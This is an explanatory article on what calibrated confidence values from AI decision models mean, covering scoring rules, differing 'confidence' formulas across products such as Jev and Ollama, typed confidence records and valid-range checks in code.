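# Calibrated confidence values in AI systems: what a stated confidence must mean and how to keep it within a valid range

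## What a confidence value claims and what calibration asks of it

Many AI systems attach a confidence value to an answer, a number usually between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the answer is to be right. Software compares this number with a threshold to decide whether to act, and people use it to judge how much checking an answer needs. Confidence values are calibrated when they match how often the system is right, so that about 80% of the answers marked 0.8 are correct. Meteorologists worked out most of the theory for rain forecasts, decades before anyone applied it to language models.

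A customer writes to a support desk that the company took the same payment twice. A model reads the message, picks one of five departments and returns "billing, 0.97", and software forwards the ticket before anyone has seen it. Brom and Weigang (2026) start from this output in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* and ask what the software can justifiably do based on the number. They study typed decision models, which return a probability for each option the caller lists and write no text, but the same question applies to a chatbot that adds "I am 97% sure".

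A confidence value of 0.97 is most naturally read as a 97% chance that this ticket belongs to billing. Whether or not it does belong there, that one result can't show that 0.97 was a better number than 0.90. To check the value, we need to collect all the tickets that received 0.97, find out where each should have gone, and count how many were routed correctly. This requires recording two things for each ticket: the confidence value and whether the answer was right.

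### The definition, and why it concerns groups

Written as a formula, calibration requires that

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

for every value c that the system reports. Brom and Weigang call this top-label calibration, because it concerns only the option the system chose. Of 1,000 tickets at 0.97, about 970 should have gone to the right department and about 30 to a wrong one. Chance alone moves the count a little. If the errors are independent, anything from roughly 959 to 981 is unremarkable, while 900 would mean that the system overstates its confidence.

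The formula does not identify which 30 tickets will be misrouted. A single ticket can neither refute nor confirm the 0.97, since a calibrated system misroutes three in a hundred at that level. The exception is a confidence of exactly 1, where calibration allows no errors, so one misrouted ticket is enough to show that the system is not calibrated.

The standard illustration of calibration comes from the statistician Philip Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days to which the forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. Dawid saw an advantage in being able to check this from the forecasts and the weather alone, without having to say what the "true" probability of rain on a given Tuesday was. Defining that probability would require a set of days alike in every relevant respect, and Dawid doubted that forecasters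 could agree on one.

Two calibrated systems can give the same ticket different confidence values because they group it with different tickets. A system that reads the whole message may report 0.97, while one that reads only the subject line reports 0.60. Both are calibrated if the first is right on 97% of the tickets it scores 0.97 and the second is right on 60% of the tickets it scores 0.60.

Whether a confidence value is calibrated also depends on which cases are grouped together. Suppose half the tickets given a confidence of 0.97 are in English, where the system is right 99% of the time, and half are in Portuguese, where it is right 95% of the time. The 0.97 is exact for all the tickets combined, but too low for English and too high for Portuguese. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires confidence to match accuracy within every group named in advance. Brom and Weigang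 note that a good overall figure can conceal groups that fail this standard.

Dawid's main theorem gives another reason to check calibration against outcomes. A forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's weather before forecasting the next, must be certain that it will be calibrated in the long run. This holds even for a forecaster with a terrible record, so a forecaster's opinion of its own calibration is not evidence of whether it is calibrated.

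### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) use this example in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* to distinguish calibration from accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A system that always reports 0.3 and is right only 30% of the time is also calibrated.

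The constant 0.7 lacks discrimination, which is the power to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Three invented systems, each right on 700 of 1,000 tickets, show how the properties come apart:

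| System | Confidence reported | Right answers | Calibrated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.70 on all 1,000 | 700 | yes | 0.50 |
| Sorting | 0.95 on 500, 0.45 on 500 | 475 and 225 | yes | 0.80 |
| Inflated | 0.99 on 500, 0.90 on 500 | 475 and 225 | no | 0.80 |

If code sends every ticket that the sorting system scores below 0.5 to a person, that person reviews half the tickets and sees 275 of the 300 errors. No threshold helps with the constant system, because any threshold passes either all the tickets or none. The inflated system ranks the tickets in the same order as the sorting system, so it has the same AUROC. But a manager who trusts its confidence of 0.90 on the 500 lower-ranked tickets will expect 50 errors among them and get 275.

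Vendors do not always make clear whether their confidence values are meant to be calibrated or only to rank answers. TypeSafe, the company that makes the typed decision model Jev, says that answers with a higher probability should be more likely to be right, according to *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026). A system with inflated confidence values can still meet that description. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) attributes a stricter training goal to the company, which is that answers given a probability of 80% should be correct about 80% of the time.

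Something close to the constant system occurs in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several confidence signals from small Qwen2.5 models on the same 842 questions, about 28% of which the models answered correctly. The confidence that the models put into words had a lower expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) than the agreement among repeated answers, at 0.037 against 0.070. But agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The stated confidence had stayed near the overall success rate, and in nine of ten combinations of model and task, its calibrated version never rose above 0.50. The result may not carry over to large models, but it is a good reason not to judge a confidence value by its calibration error alone.

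### Where the number comes from

Most confidence values in use come from four procedures, each of which initially measures something other than the chance of being right.

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens and assigns each one a probability given the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the token probability of the whole answer. This product tends to be small for long answers, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.68 and the geometric mean is 0.88. Both measure how likely the model is to write those words in that context. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them, from a bare question to the prompt that had produced the answer. The average token score, computed as a geometric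 mean, rose from 0.149 to 0.732.

Verbalized confidence is a number that the model writes in its reply. Kim and Kang's prompt asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The method is popular largely because anyone with access to a chatbot can use it. The number's meaning depends on when the model is asked for it. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, distinguishes between a model's estimate of its chance of getting a question right, given before it answers, and its estimate about a solution it has already written.

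A developer can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and use the share of samples that agree as the confidence value. Eight matching answers out of ten give 0.8, and ten matching answers give 1.0 even if they are all wrong. With free text, the software must first decide which answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy does this by grouping answers that imply each other, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, and then measures how widely the samples spread over the groups.

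The ticket's confidence of 0.97 is a probability computed directly over the listed options. The model computes a score z for each option and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(z) for one option by the sum of exp(z) over all of them. The probabilities add up to 1, and the largest serves as the confidence. Token probabilities for the same five department names would usually add up to less than 1, because the model also assigns some probability to other text. Because the total is fixed, a high probability for one option forces a low probability for the others, even when two options are right. In one example from *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, three decision models each gave more than 0.90 to one suitable passage and less than 0.10 to another. If a ticket concerns both billing and a technical fault, a low probability for the technical team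 would not mean that the team was a wrong choice.

Brom and Weigang point out that neither of the usual stages of language-model training, predicting the next token and tuning to human preferences, requires the stated probability that an answer is right to match how often such answers are right. One source of confidence values also can't substitute for another. In the Qwen2.5 models, Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation between raw verbalized confidence and the other signals (a pooled rank correlation of 0.086). Anyone reporting that one source is calibrated therefore has to specify which one, and the finding provides little information about the others.

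### Scores that make honesty the best policy

In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was worried about forecasters who played the system. Faced with a scoring scheme, a forecaster might report whatever scored best and not what he expected the weather to do. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that leaves nothing to gain from this. For a single stated probability it takes the form

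Brier score = (c − a)²

where c is the confidence and a is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. One averages over all cases, and lower is better. At 0.97 a right answer costs 0.0009 and a wrong one 0.94.

To see why honesty pays, suppose that an answer of some kind is right at a rate q and the system states c. With probability q the cost is (1 − c)², and with probability 1 − q it is c². The expected score is

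q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = q − 2qc + c² = q(1 − q) + (c − q)².

The term q(1 − q) does not contain c, so the stated confidence does not affect it. It reflects how uncertain the case is, given what the system can tell about it. The term (c − q)² is the error added by stating a value other than q, and it is zero only when c = q. If the true rate is 0.8, the average squared error is 0.16 for a stated confidence of 0.8, 0.189 for 0.97 and 0.25 for 0.5.

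Fewer scoring rules have this property than one might expect. Scoring by the absolute difference between c and a, for example, lacks it. The expected penalty is q + c(1 − 2q), which is linear in c. When q is above one half, the penalty falls as c rises, so the best report is 1. At a true rate of 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected penalty of 0.32, while reporting 1 gives 0.20.

Statisticians call a score proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected result, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe such scores as encouraging the forecaster to be honest. The other strictly proper score in wide use is the logarithmic score, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace to work by Good in 1952:

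logarithmic score = −log(c) if the answer was right, −log(1 − c) if it was wrong.

The expected logarithmic score, −q log(c) − (1 − q) log(1 − c), is also lowest at c = q. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats extreme mistakes. With natural logarithms, a wrong answer scores 3.5 at a confidence of 0.97 and infinity at 1.00, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. A single wrong answer at 1.00 therefore makes the average logarithmic score infinite, even over thousands of good answers.

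The term q(1 − q) shrinks as q moves towards 0 or 1, so a system can also lower its average Brier score by sorting its cases. The constant system in the table scores 0.210 and the sorting system 0.148, although both are perfectly calibrated. The inflated system scores 0.250, worse than the constant one, because its overstatement raises the score more than its good ranking lowers it. Brier made the same point about rain forecasts, writing that good agreement between forecast and observed rates did not show how useful the forecasts were, and that the most useful ones generally lay near the ends of the scale.

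The decomposition also measures the penalty for overstated confidence, which is common in current language models. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. The values clustered near the top of the range for both wrong and right answers. If a model solves a question 30% of the time, stating 0.9 gives an average penalty of 0.21 + 0.36 = 0.57, compared with 0.21 for stating 0.3.

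Brier scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because papers use different formulas. Brier summed the squared differences over every possible outcome, including both rain and no rain, so his scale ran from 0 to 2. His ten example forecasts scored 0.19, and forecasting the base rate of 0.3 each time would have scored 0.42. The single-probability formula halves these scores to 0.095 and 0.21. Brom and Weigang also sum over all the options, while Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the single probability.

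Developers can train a model on a strictly proper score, as the code for Laya, an open typed decision model, does. But Brom and Weigang stress that propriety describes the training objective and guarantees nothing about how the trained model will behave on new data.

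## From a bare number to a typed confidence

Each of these scores takes c to be the probability that the answer is right. A program that reads a field named "confidence" often can't tell whether it holds such a probability. It may hold a measure of how far the chosen option leads the others, or a placeholder for a value that nobody computed. A confidence value that arrives with no record of what it refers to is a bare number. A typed confidence carries that record along with it, in seven fields:

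- the event: what must be true for the answer to count as right, and who or what settles it
- the options that the system chose among
- the formula that produced the number
- the scale, including the allowed values and the rounding
- the source of the number, with the versions of the model and the software
- the population: the cases on which someone has compared such numbers with outcomes
- the status: whether a confidence value exists at all

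The word "typed" comes from programming, where the type of a value determines what software may do with it.

### The typed decision interface

Typed decision models already supply some of these fields. TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in mid-September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), summed up the product as "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out". The caller sends the state, which is the text or data to judge, along with one or more questions, each with a closed list of allowed answers. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of the first 28 papers on Jev and its imitators, points out that a conventional classifier's list of answers is fixed in training, while the caller of a typed decision model can write a new list for every request.

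OpenAI's Decisions API followed within weeks, and Willison (2026), in *Release*, found it very similar to Jev's, with the same three types of question:

| Question | Jev's name | OpenAI's name | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these? | Choice | choice | one of the listed options |
| How much? | Score | score | a rating against ordered levels |
| Is this true? | Noul | predicate | the probability that it is true |

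For a Choice or a Score, Jev also returns the probability of every option or level and a separate number called "confidence". For a Noul, it returns only one probability.

A complete response can contain probabilities, a score and confidence values. Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer, adopted Jev's format in September. Ollama (2026) gives the example of a ticket from a customer who had been charged twice and wanted the extra payment back. Nimble, an open decision model, gave billing a probability of 0.985, technical 0.012 and "other" 0.003, with a confidence of 0.922. It gave a probability of 0.997 that the customer was asking for a refund. For urgency, it gave "Routine" a probability of 0.378, "Soon" 0.429 and "Urgent" 0.193, with a score of 0.815 and a confidence of 0.046.

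The score is the probability-weighted average of the levels, counted as 0, 1 and 2: 0.429 + 2 × 0.193 = 0.815. It can be as high as 2, so it is not a probability. The 0.046 is not a probability either. Reading it as the chance that "Soon" is the right level would understate the model's probability for that level, 0.429, by a factor of about nine.

The makers differ in how much they explain. TypeSafe advertises Jev's probabilities as calibrated and names its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. OpenAI's predicate estimates the probability that a condition is true, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The data company Snowflake sells a model with the same three question types. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions* recommends using the model's probabilities and confidence values to decide which results go to a human reviewer,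 but this advice doesn't explain what the numbers mean.

Two companies with other kinds of products define their scores more exactly. Box (2026), whose software extracts data from business documents, explains that a score of 0.875 means 87.5%, approximates the probability that the extracted value is correct, and comes from the agreement among several language model responses. Box thus specifies the scale, the event and the source. GPTZero classifies documents as written by humans, by AI or by both. Its *How do I turn the probabilities from your API into outcomes?* explains that 90% means the detector is right 90% of the time on similar documents, which specifies an event and, roughly, a population.

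### One field name, several formulas

Ollama's "confidence" changed its formula between two versions of the program. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, ran seven open decision models through Ollama and compared the confidence in each response with the probabilities beside it. The documentation described the field only as showing "how concentrated the probabilities are". Delaunay found that Ollama computes it from the probabilities alone, so it adds no separate estimate of the model's uncertainty. In version 0.40.13 the formula was

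c_ent = 1 − H(p) / ln K, where H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

Here K is the number of options and H(p) is the entropy of the probabilities, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and ln K when every option has the same share. In version 0.40.16, all seven models returned

c_margin = (max p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

which measures how far the top probability lies above an even split, as a fraction of the greatest possible distance. Both formulas give 0 for an even split and 1 for certainty. The name of the field and its range therefore stayed the same.

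Delaunay works through an example with probabilities (0.896, 0.061, 0.043). Their entropy is 0.098 + 0.171 + 0.135 = 0.404, and ln 3 is 1.099, so the older formula gives 1 − 0.404/1.099 = 0.632. The newer formula gives (0.896 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.844. The model's probability that its answer is right is 0.896, which differs from both values.

Suppose a support desk forwards every ticket with a confidence of at least 0.80 and sends the rest to a person. Under version 0.40.13, this ticket gets 0.632 and goes to a person. After the update, it gets 0.844 and the software forwards it unread, even though the model and its prediction for the ticket have not changed. Neither value raises an error, because both would pass a range check.

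The formula also affects any calibration test. If the model's top probabilities are perfectly calibrated, answers like this one are right 89.6% of the time. A tester who treats the "confidence" field as the probability of being right will report that the model is underconfident, by 26 percentage points in the older version and by 5 in the newer.

Brom and Weigang found three formulas in use across just two products. Laya returns the top probability under the name "answer_confidence" and the entropy formula under the name "confidence". Jev's "confidence", as Brom and Weigang give it from TypeSafe's documentation, is

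c_J = (K max p − 1) / (K − 1),

which is Ollama's newer formula with top and bottom multiplied by K. A developer who replaces Laya with Jev and goes on reading the field "confidence" therefore switches formulas without touching the code.

Sometimes this does no harm. As long as the number of options stays fixed, c_J rises in a straight line with the top probability, so both put answers in the same order, and every cut-off on one has an exact equivalent on the other. With two options the entropy formula also gives that order. With three or more it may not, as two invented tickets show:

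| Probabilities | Top probability | c_J | Entropy formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.55, 0.45, 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The entropy formula gives the second ticket a higher confidence because the model has ruled out one option, even though the option it chose is less likely to be right than its choice for the first ticket. A reviewer who has time to check only the less confident ticket would therefore check the second when going by top probability, but the first when going by the entropy formula.

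Even with c_J, the same value can correspond to different top probabilities when questions have different numbers of options. A c_J of 0.90 corresponds to a top probability of 0.95 with two options and 0.92 with five.

The "billing, 0.97" in the first example could have any of the three meanings. With five departments and calibrated probabilities, 30 of 1,000 such tickets would be misrouted if 0.97 is the top probability. If it is c_J, the top probability is 0.976 and 24 would be misrouted. If it comes from the entropy formula, the top probability is above 0.99 and 7 or 8 would be misrouted.

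Jev's confidence formula is in some doubt. An unofficial Japanese guide, *Jev 図解ガイド*, reproduces a response from TypeSafe's quick-start page with probabilities of 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001 and a confidence of 0.596. The formula that Brom and Weigang give would make the confidence 0.76, while the entropy formula gives 0.594, which matches apart from rounding. The example may come from an earlier version, because its probabilities have three decimals and the studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed found Jev's probabilities rounded to two. If so, Jev's confidence has gone through the same change as Ollama's. A formula field in the response would show which formula was used.

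### What counts as right, and among which options

A more ordinary problem is that nobody has written down what the number is a probability of. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows Jev's recorded answer to whether a customer wants a refund as "no, 0.93", with "P(yes) 0.07" beside it. Both describe the same answer, but 0.93 is the probability that the answer is right, and 0.07 is the probability that the customer wants a refund. Willison tested OpenAI's interface by asking whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0. A program that sends every answer below 0.8 to a person would send this one for review, even though the model was almost certain that the picture contained no mammals.

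*LangChain4j Decision Models* (Eisele, 2026) describes a test of whether a small model could check an action before software carried it out. The user asked for a refund of exactly 19 cents, and the proposed action was a refund of €19. The model gave the action an "alignment" score of 0.936, above Eisele's cut-off of 0.90, so the program accepted a refund 100 times too large. "Alignment" was not defined to require a matching amount, so the score may have reflected only that the refund was for the right order and the right customer.

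Delaunay measured how much the wording of the event can affect accuracy and calibration. The test used 300 artificial emergency-room notes, split equally among patients who needed resuscitation, urgent cases and minor cases. When asked "Does the patient require immediate care?", the decision model Tev1-4B answered yes for every patient in the first two groups. The correct answer was yes only for the first group, so accuracy was 0.667 and the expected calibration error was 0.269. Delaunay then rewrote the question to ask about life-saving resuscitation as opposed to urgent or non-urgent care. On the same notes, accuracy rose to 0.887 and the calibration error fell to 0.070.

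All five models with at least 3 billion parameters improved in the same way. Laya, which is much smaller, got worse: its calibration error rose from 0.025 to 0.109. Its error on the original question had been low because it answered no for most of the notes, including those for two thirds of the patients who needed resuscitation.

It's hard to call the first set of answers wrong, because an urgent patient does need care soon, and the model's answers referred to a different event than the answer key did. Some tools now let developers define the event in words. In the Java toolkit that Spring (2026) describes, a developer asking whether a customer reports a defect can spell out what yes means ("Part of the item does not work as it should") and what no means.

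The event field also needs to specify how the outcome is judged. A support desk might count the ticket as correctly routed if billing closed it, or if a supervisor who reads it afterwards would have sent it to billing. These rules give different results whenever billing closes a ticket that should have gone to another team, so a confidence calibrated under one rule can be miscalibrated under the other.

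The record should also include the list of options. If the list has no entry such as "none of the above", some department will rank first even for a ticket that fits none of them.

Options can also change after the model has answered. Delaunay used HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to catch models that rely on superficial cues. The models chose among three options: the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. HANS only tests for implication, so the probabilities of the other two options must be added. For a response of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), implication has 0.40 and the merged option "no implication" has 0.60, so the answer is no. But Ollama computed its confidence from the 0.40 before the merger. The result, (0.40 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.10, measures the lead of implication, which is no longer the answer.

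In all seven models, this outdated confidence was worse than the merged probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For Tev1-0.8B, the ranking error was 0.191 with the outdated confidence and 0.136 with the merged probability. Anyone who merges options has to recompute the confidence from the merged probabilities, which is only possible if the response includes the full list.

Other questions in the same request can also change a model's answers. When Delaunay sent a yes/no question along with a multiple-choice question about the same text, Nimble-9B changed 15.2% of its multiple-choice answers. Adding an irrelevant question about whether the text was in English had almost no effect. For some models, then, the record of a confidence value should include the other questions in the request.

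### Scale, source and population

The scale of a confidence value includes its endpoints and step size, as well as the choice between 0.97 and 97%. Tang and Zheng report that Jev's probabilities run from 0.01 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, and that one study found no zero among 2.4 million answers. If Jev rounds to the nearest step, a 1.00 can stand for 0.995, which allows five errors in a thousand where an exact 1 allows none. A tester who doesn't know about the rounding will give a rounded 1.00 and an exact 1 the same logarithmic score.

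Token probabilities, verbalized confidence, agreement among samples and probabilities over options can all appear as a decimal between 0 and 1. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, objects to software that treats the words "90% confident" in a model's reply as a 90% probability of being right, since the model generated those words the same way as the rest of its text. Once a program copies the number into a database column named "confidence", its origin is lost unless a source field records it.

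The version should be recorded with the source and must identify one particular model. The Japanese guide's quick-start request names "jev-latest", which will refer to a different model after the next release. The version of the software that runs the model should also be recorded. Besides the change of formula, Delaunay found that asking Tev1-0.8B several questions at once changed many of its yes/no answers under Ollama 0.40.13 but hardly any under 0.40.16.

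Vendors are less able to fill in the population field for their customers than any other field. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that calibration depends on the data as much as on the model. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive very different mail, yet Jev gives the same email the same probability at both.

Suppose half of one company's mail is spam and a tenth of the other's, and that spam and ordinary mail each look the same at both companies. If 70% of the emails marked 0.70 at the first company are spam, the odds that such an email is spam are 7 to 3. At the second company the odds are a ninth of that, or 7 to 27, so only about 21% of the emails marked 0.70 are spam.

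Molas concludes that customers should treat Jev's numbers as scores and recalibrate them on their own labelled examples, but the title claims more than the argument supports. The same change in the mail that lowers 0.70 to 0.21 lowers 0.997 only to 0.97, so the population matters much less when the text nearly settles the question. A claim of calibration can also be true when the population is stated, but a claim without a stated population fails because nobody can test it.

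There is evidence that Jev has this problem. Brom and Weigang chose a cut-off on English requests so that 95% of the answers above it would be right, then applied it to 51 other locales (combinations of language and region). Accuracy above the cut-off reached 95% in 8 of them. GPTZero acknowledges this limit with the phrase "similar documents", but leaves the customer to judge what counts as similar.

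### When there is no confidence to report

Some systems return a confidence value even when they have no confidence score to report. Apple's Vision framework, which developers use to find faces, text and other things in images, attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to its results, but a value of 1.0 can mean that confidence does not apply to that kind of result. The programming language Turn fills in 0.5 when no score exists.

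Apple's 1.0 passes every cut-off a developer could set, so software will treat these results as its most reliable. Turn's 0.5 looks more cautious, but no later check can distinguish it from the 0.5 a system reports after examining a case and finding it evenly balanced. Filling in 0.5 for missing scores also distorts averages. If 900 answers have a mean confidence of 0.95 and 100 more have no score, the substitution lowers the reported mean to 0.905, and someone may look for a fault in a model that hasn't changed.

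The remedy is a separate status field, with the confidence value left empty. It helps to include the reason, because a program should handle a result for which confidence makes no sense differently from a request that timed out. Ollama's response omits the confidence field for yes/no answers, which is safe as long as the receiving program doesn't fill in a default. "Not available" also differs from "none of the above", which means the model classified the ticket and its answer has a probability like any other.

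### Whether a single number can be enough

Critics who speak of "confidence laundering" object that a single number is not enough to express confidence. The decision theorist Brian Hill distinguishes the probability of an event from a person's confidence in that probability. A coin that has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses and a coin that has never been tossed may both get a probability of 0.5 for heads, but only the first probability has evidence to support it. Hill argues that this difference should affect what people do, because decisions with higher stakes call for probabilities held with more confidence.

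The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. The likelihood scale puts probabilities into words, so "very likely" means at least 90%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. By these definitions, the ticket's 0.97 is a likelihood, although AI products call it a confidence.

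A typed confidence can meet much of the objection, because its population field holds much of what Hill and the climate panel want to know. Suppose one desk has checked 400 tickets with confidence values around 0.97 and found that 388 were routed correctly. The true rate is then probably between 0.95 and 0.98. Another desk has checked 30 such tickets and found 29 routed correctly, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.83 to 0.99. Both desks would report 0.97, but a manager who sees the counts might let the software pay refunds at the first desk and only forward tickets at the second.

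Giving a confidence value a type doesn't reveal why the number is low. A ticket about a double charge that followed a software crash could get 0.5 for billing and 0.5 for technical because it could reasonably go to either department. A ticket in a language the model barely knows could get the same numbers because the model can't tell which department fits. More information from the customer wouldn't help with either ticket, and a translator would help only with the second, but the two records would look identical. Telling them apart requires a second measurement, such as how closely each ticket resembles those in the population that someone has checked.

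### An example record

The desk has added a sixth option for tickets that belong to none of its five departments. A typed confidence for the ticket might look like this, with invented figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 0.97 |
| Status | available |
| Event | a supervisor who reads the closed ticket names billing as the right department |
| Options | billing 0.970, technical 0.012, accounts 0.008, sales 0.004, deliveries 0.003, none of these 0.003; no other question in the request |
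| Formula | the largest of the six probabilities |
| Scale | a probability from 0 to 1, rounded to three decimals |
| Source | probabilities over the options, from decision model M, version 1.3, run by software version 2.0.4 |
| Population | 2,000 tickets in English from October 2026; among the 400 with values from 0.95 to 0.99 (mean 0.97), 388 correctly routed |

Most of these entries are the same for every ticket, so a program can store them once and give each confidence value a reference to them. The six probabilities are worth keeping with each ticket because they can be used to recompute the confidence with another formula or after merging two departments, which is impossible from the 0.97 alone.

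When a ticket arrives in Portuguese, the program can detect that the population does not cover it. If the operator updates the software to version 2.0.5, the source no longer matches the one someone checked, and the program can hold back automatic forwarding until someone checks again. If the model fails to respond, the status becomes "not available: no response" and the value stays empty.

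## Choosing the valid range and checking it in code

The scale entry in this record allows any value from 0 to 1, which is too wide. The 0.97 is the largest of six probabilities that add up to 1. The largest must be at least 1/6 (about 0.167), because six values below 1/6 would total less than 1. A check for 0 to 1 would accept 0.10, which is too low to be the largest of the six.

### Ranges for different kinds of score

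The valid range follows from the formula and, for many formulas, from the number of options:

| Score | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability among K options | 1/K (0.5 for two, 0.2 for five) | 1 |
| Rescaled score, (K × top probability − 1)/(K − 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0 | 1 |
| Average level, with L levels numbered from 0 | 0 | L − 1 |
| Log-probability, ln p | −∞ | 0 |
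| Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) | −∞ | ∞ |

Forcing a score into the wrong range can change its meaning. Jevals had Jev rate a customer's frustration on four levels, from "Calm" (0) to "Angry" (3), and got an average of 2.34. Clamping this to the interval from 0 to 1, which means replacing a value outside the interval with the nearest value inside it, would give 1, the number for "Mildly annoyed". A log-probability of −0.03 stands for a probability of 0.97, but clamping it to the same interval gives 0. The right conversion is exp(−0.03), as in GEPA, a library for improving prompts. Some scores have no fixed limits. According to the documentation of scio, a Python library, its confidence scores can be any real number and only their order matters.

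A lower limit above 0 also restricts how well confidence can be calibrated. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev an edited version of a well-known probability puzzle with two options. Jev chose the wrong option in all 500 responses, giving it an average probability between 0.97 and 0.98. Calibration would have required a confidence of 0, but the higher of two options' probabilities can't fall below 0.5.

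The same responses help show which formula Jev uses for its "confidence". In one order of the options, the wrong answer had an average probability of 0.9715. Jev returned a confidence of 0.9428, which matches the rescaled score of 0.943 rather than the entropy formula's result of about 0.81. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the rescaled formula for the next version, 1.14. A range check on this field should therefore start at 0, even for two options.

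For ratings on ordered levels, Jev's confidence has a clamp built into it. Imperatrice and colleagues give the formula as

c = max(0, 1 − D/D_unif),

where D is the probability-weighted distance from the most likely level, and D_unif is the average distance of all levels from the middle of the scale. With three levels, D_unif is 2/3. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 give D = 0.67, so the value before clamping is −0.005. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49 give D = 0.99 and a value of −0.485. The formula returns 0 for both, although the second model is torn between the two ends of the scale and the first is not.

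A full distribution must also add up to 1, allowing for rounding. Three equal probabilities rounded to two decimals are 0.33 each and add up to 0.99. Rounding moves each value by at most 0.005, so a check for K options should accept totals within 0.005K of 1. The lower limit needs a similar allowance, since 1/3 rounds down to 0.33.

This rule applies when one question covers all the options and exactly one of them is right. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each of three mutually exclusive labels for 160 items. Each probability was between 0 and 1, but the three added up to 1.14 on average. Dividing them by their total would make them add up to 1, but it wouldn't show which of the three had been too high.

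### Fractions, percentages and the value 1

A support desk may receive 0.97 from one system and 97 from another and store both in the same column. A check for 0 to 1 catches the 97 but not a 1, which means 100% as a fraction and 1% as a percentage. A check for 0 to 100 is weaker, because every fraction passes it.

Programmers sometimes guess the scale with a rule such as "if the value is above 1, divide by 100". This converts 97 correctly, but it leaves a 1 that means 1% unchanged, so it counts as certainty. It also turns a faulty 1.5 into 0.015, which looks like an ordinary low confidence.

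Documentation can add to the confusion. Dedoc, a library that extracts text from documents, describes a confidence field in the same line as "percents" and as a number from 0 to 1, but the code accepts only 0 to 1. According to the newsletter The Creativity Byte, earlier versions of Ocsai, a tool for scoring creativity tests, returned a confidence from 1 to 3, while the new measure runs from 0 to 1. A stored 1 could therefore be one end of the old scale or certainty on the new one.

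The safest place to convert a confidence value is where it enters the program, using a function named for the scale it accepts. Anno, a Rust library that finds names and other entities in text, has a function called "from_percent" that takes values from 0 to 100, according to the docs.rs page *Struct Confidence*. Passing 1 to this function means 1%, while passing 1 to the ordinary constructor means certainty.

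The choice of scale may affect the value of a verbalized confidence as well as its format. In an informal test reported in HackerNoon's *Float vs Int Confidence Scores*, language models agreed more closely with each other and across repeated runs when the prompt asked for decimals rather than integers. Dividing an integer confidence by 100 may therefore give a different number from the one the model would have written as a decimal.

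### Whether to allow 0 and 1

Few systems can justify a confidence of exactly 1. Brom and Weigang tested Jev on requests in Portuguese and found that 724 of the 728 answers with a rounded confidence of 1.00 were right. That is 99.45%, with a 95% interval from 98.60% to 99.85%. The result rules out a literal 100% but is consistent with a probability of 0.995 or more, which rounds to 1.00.

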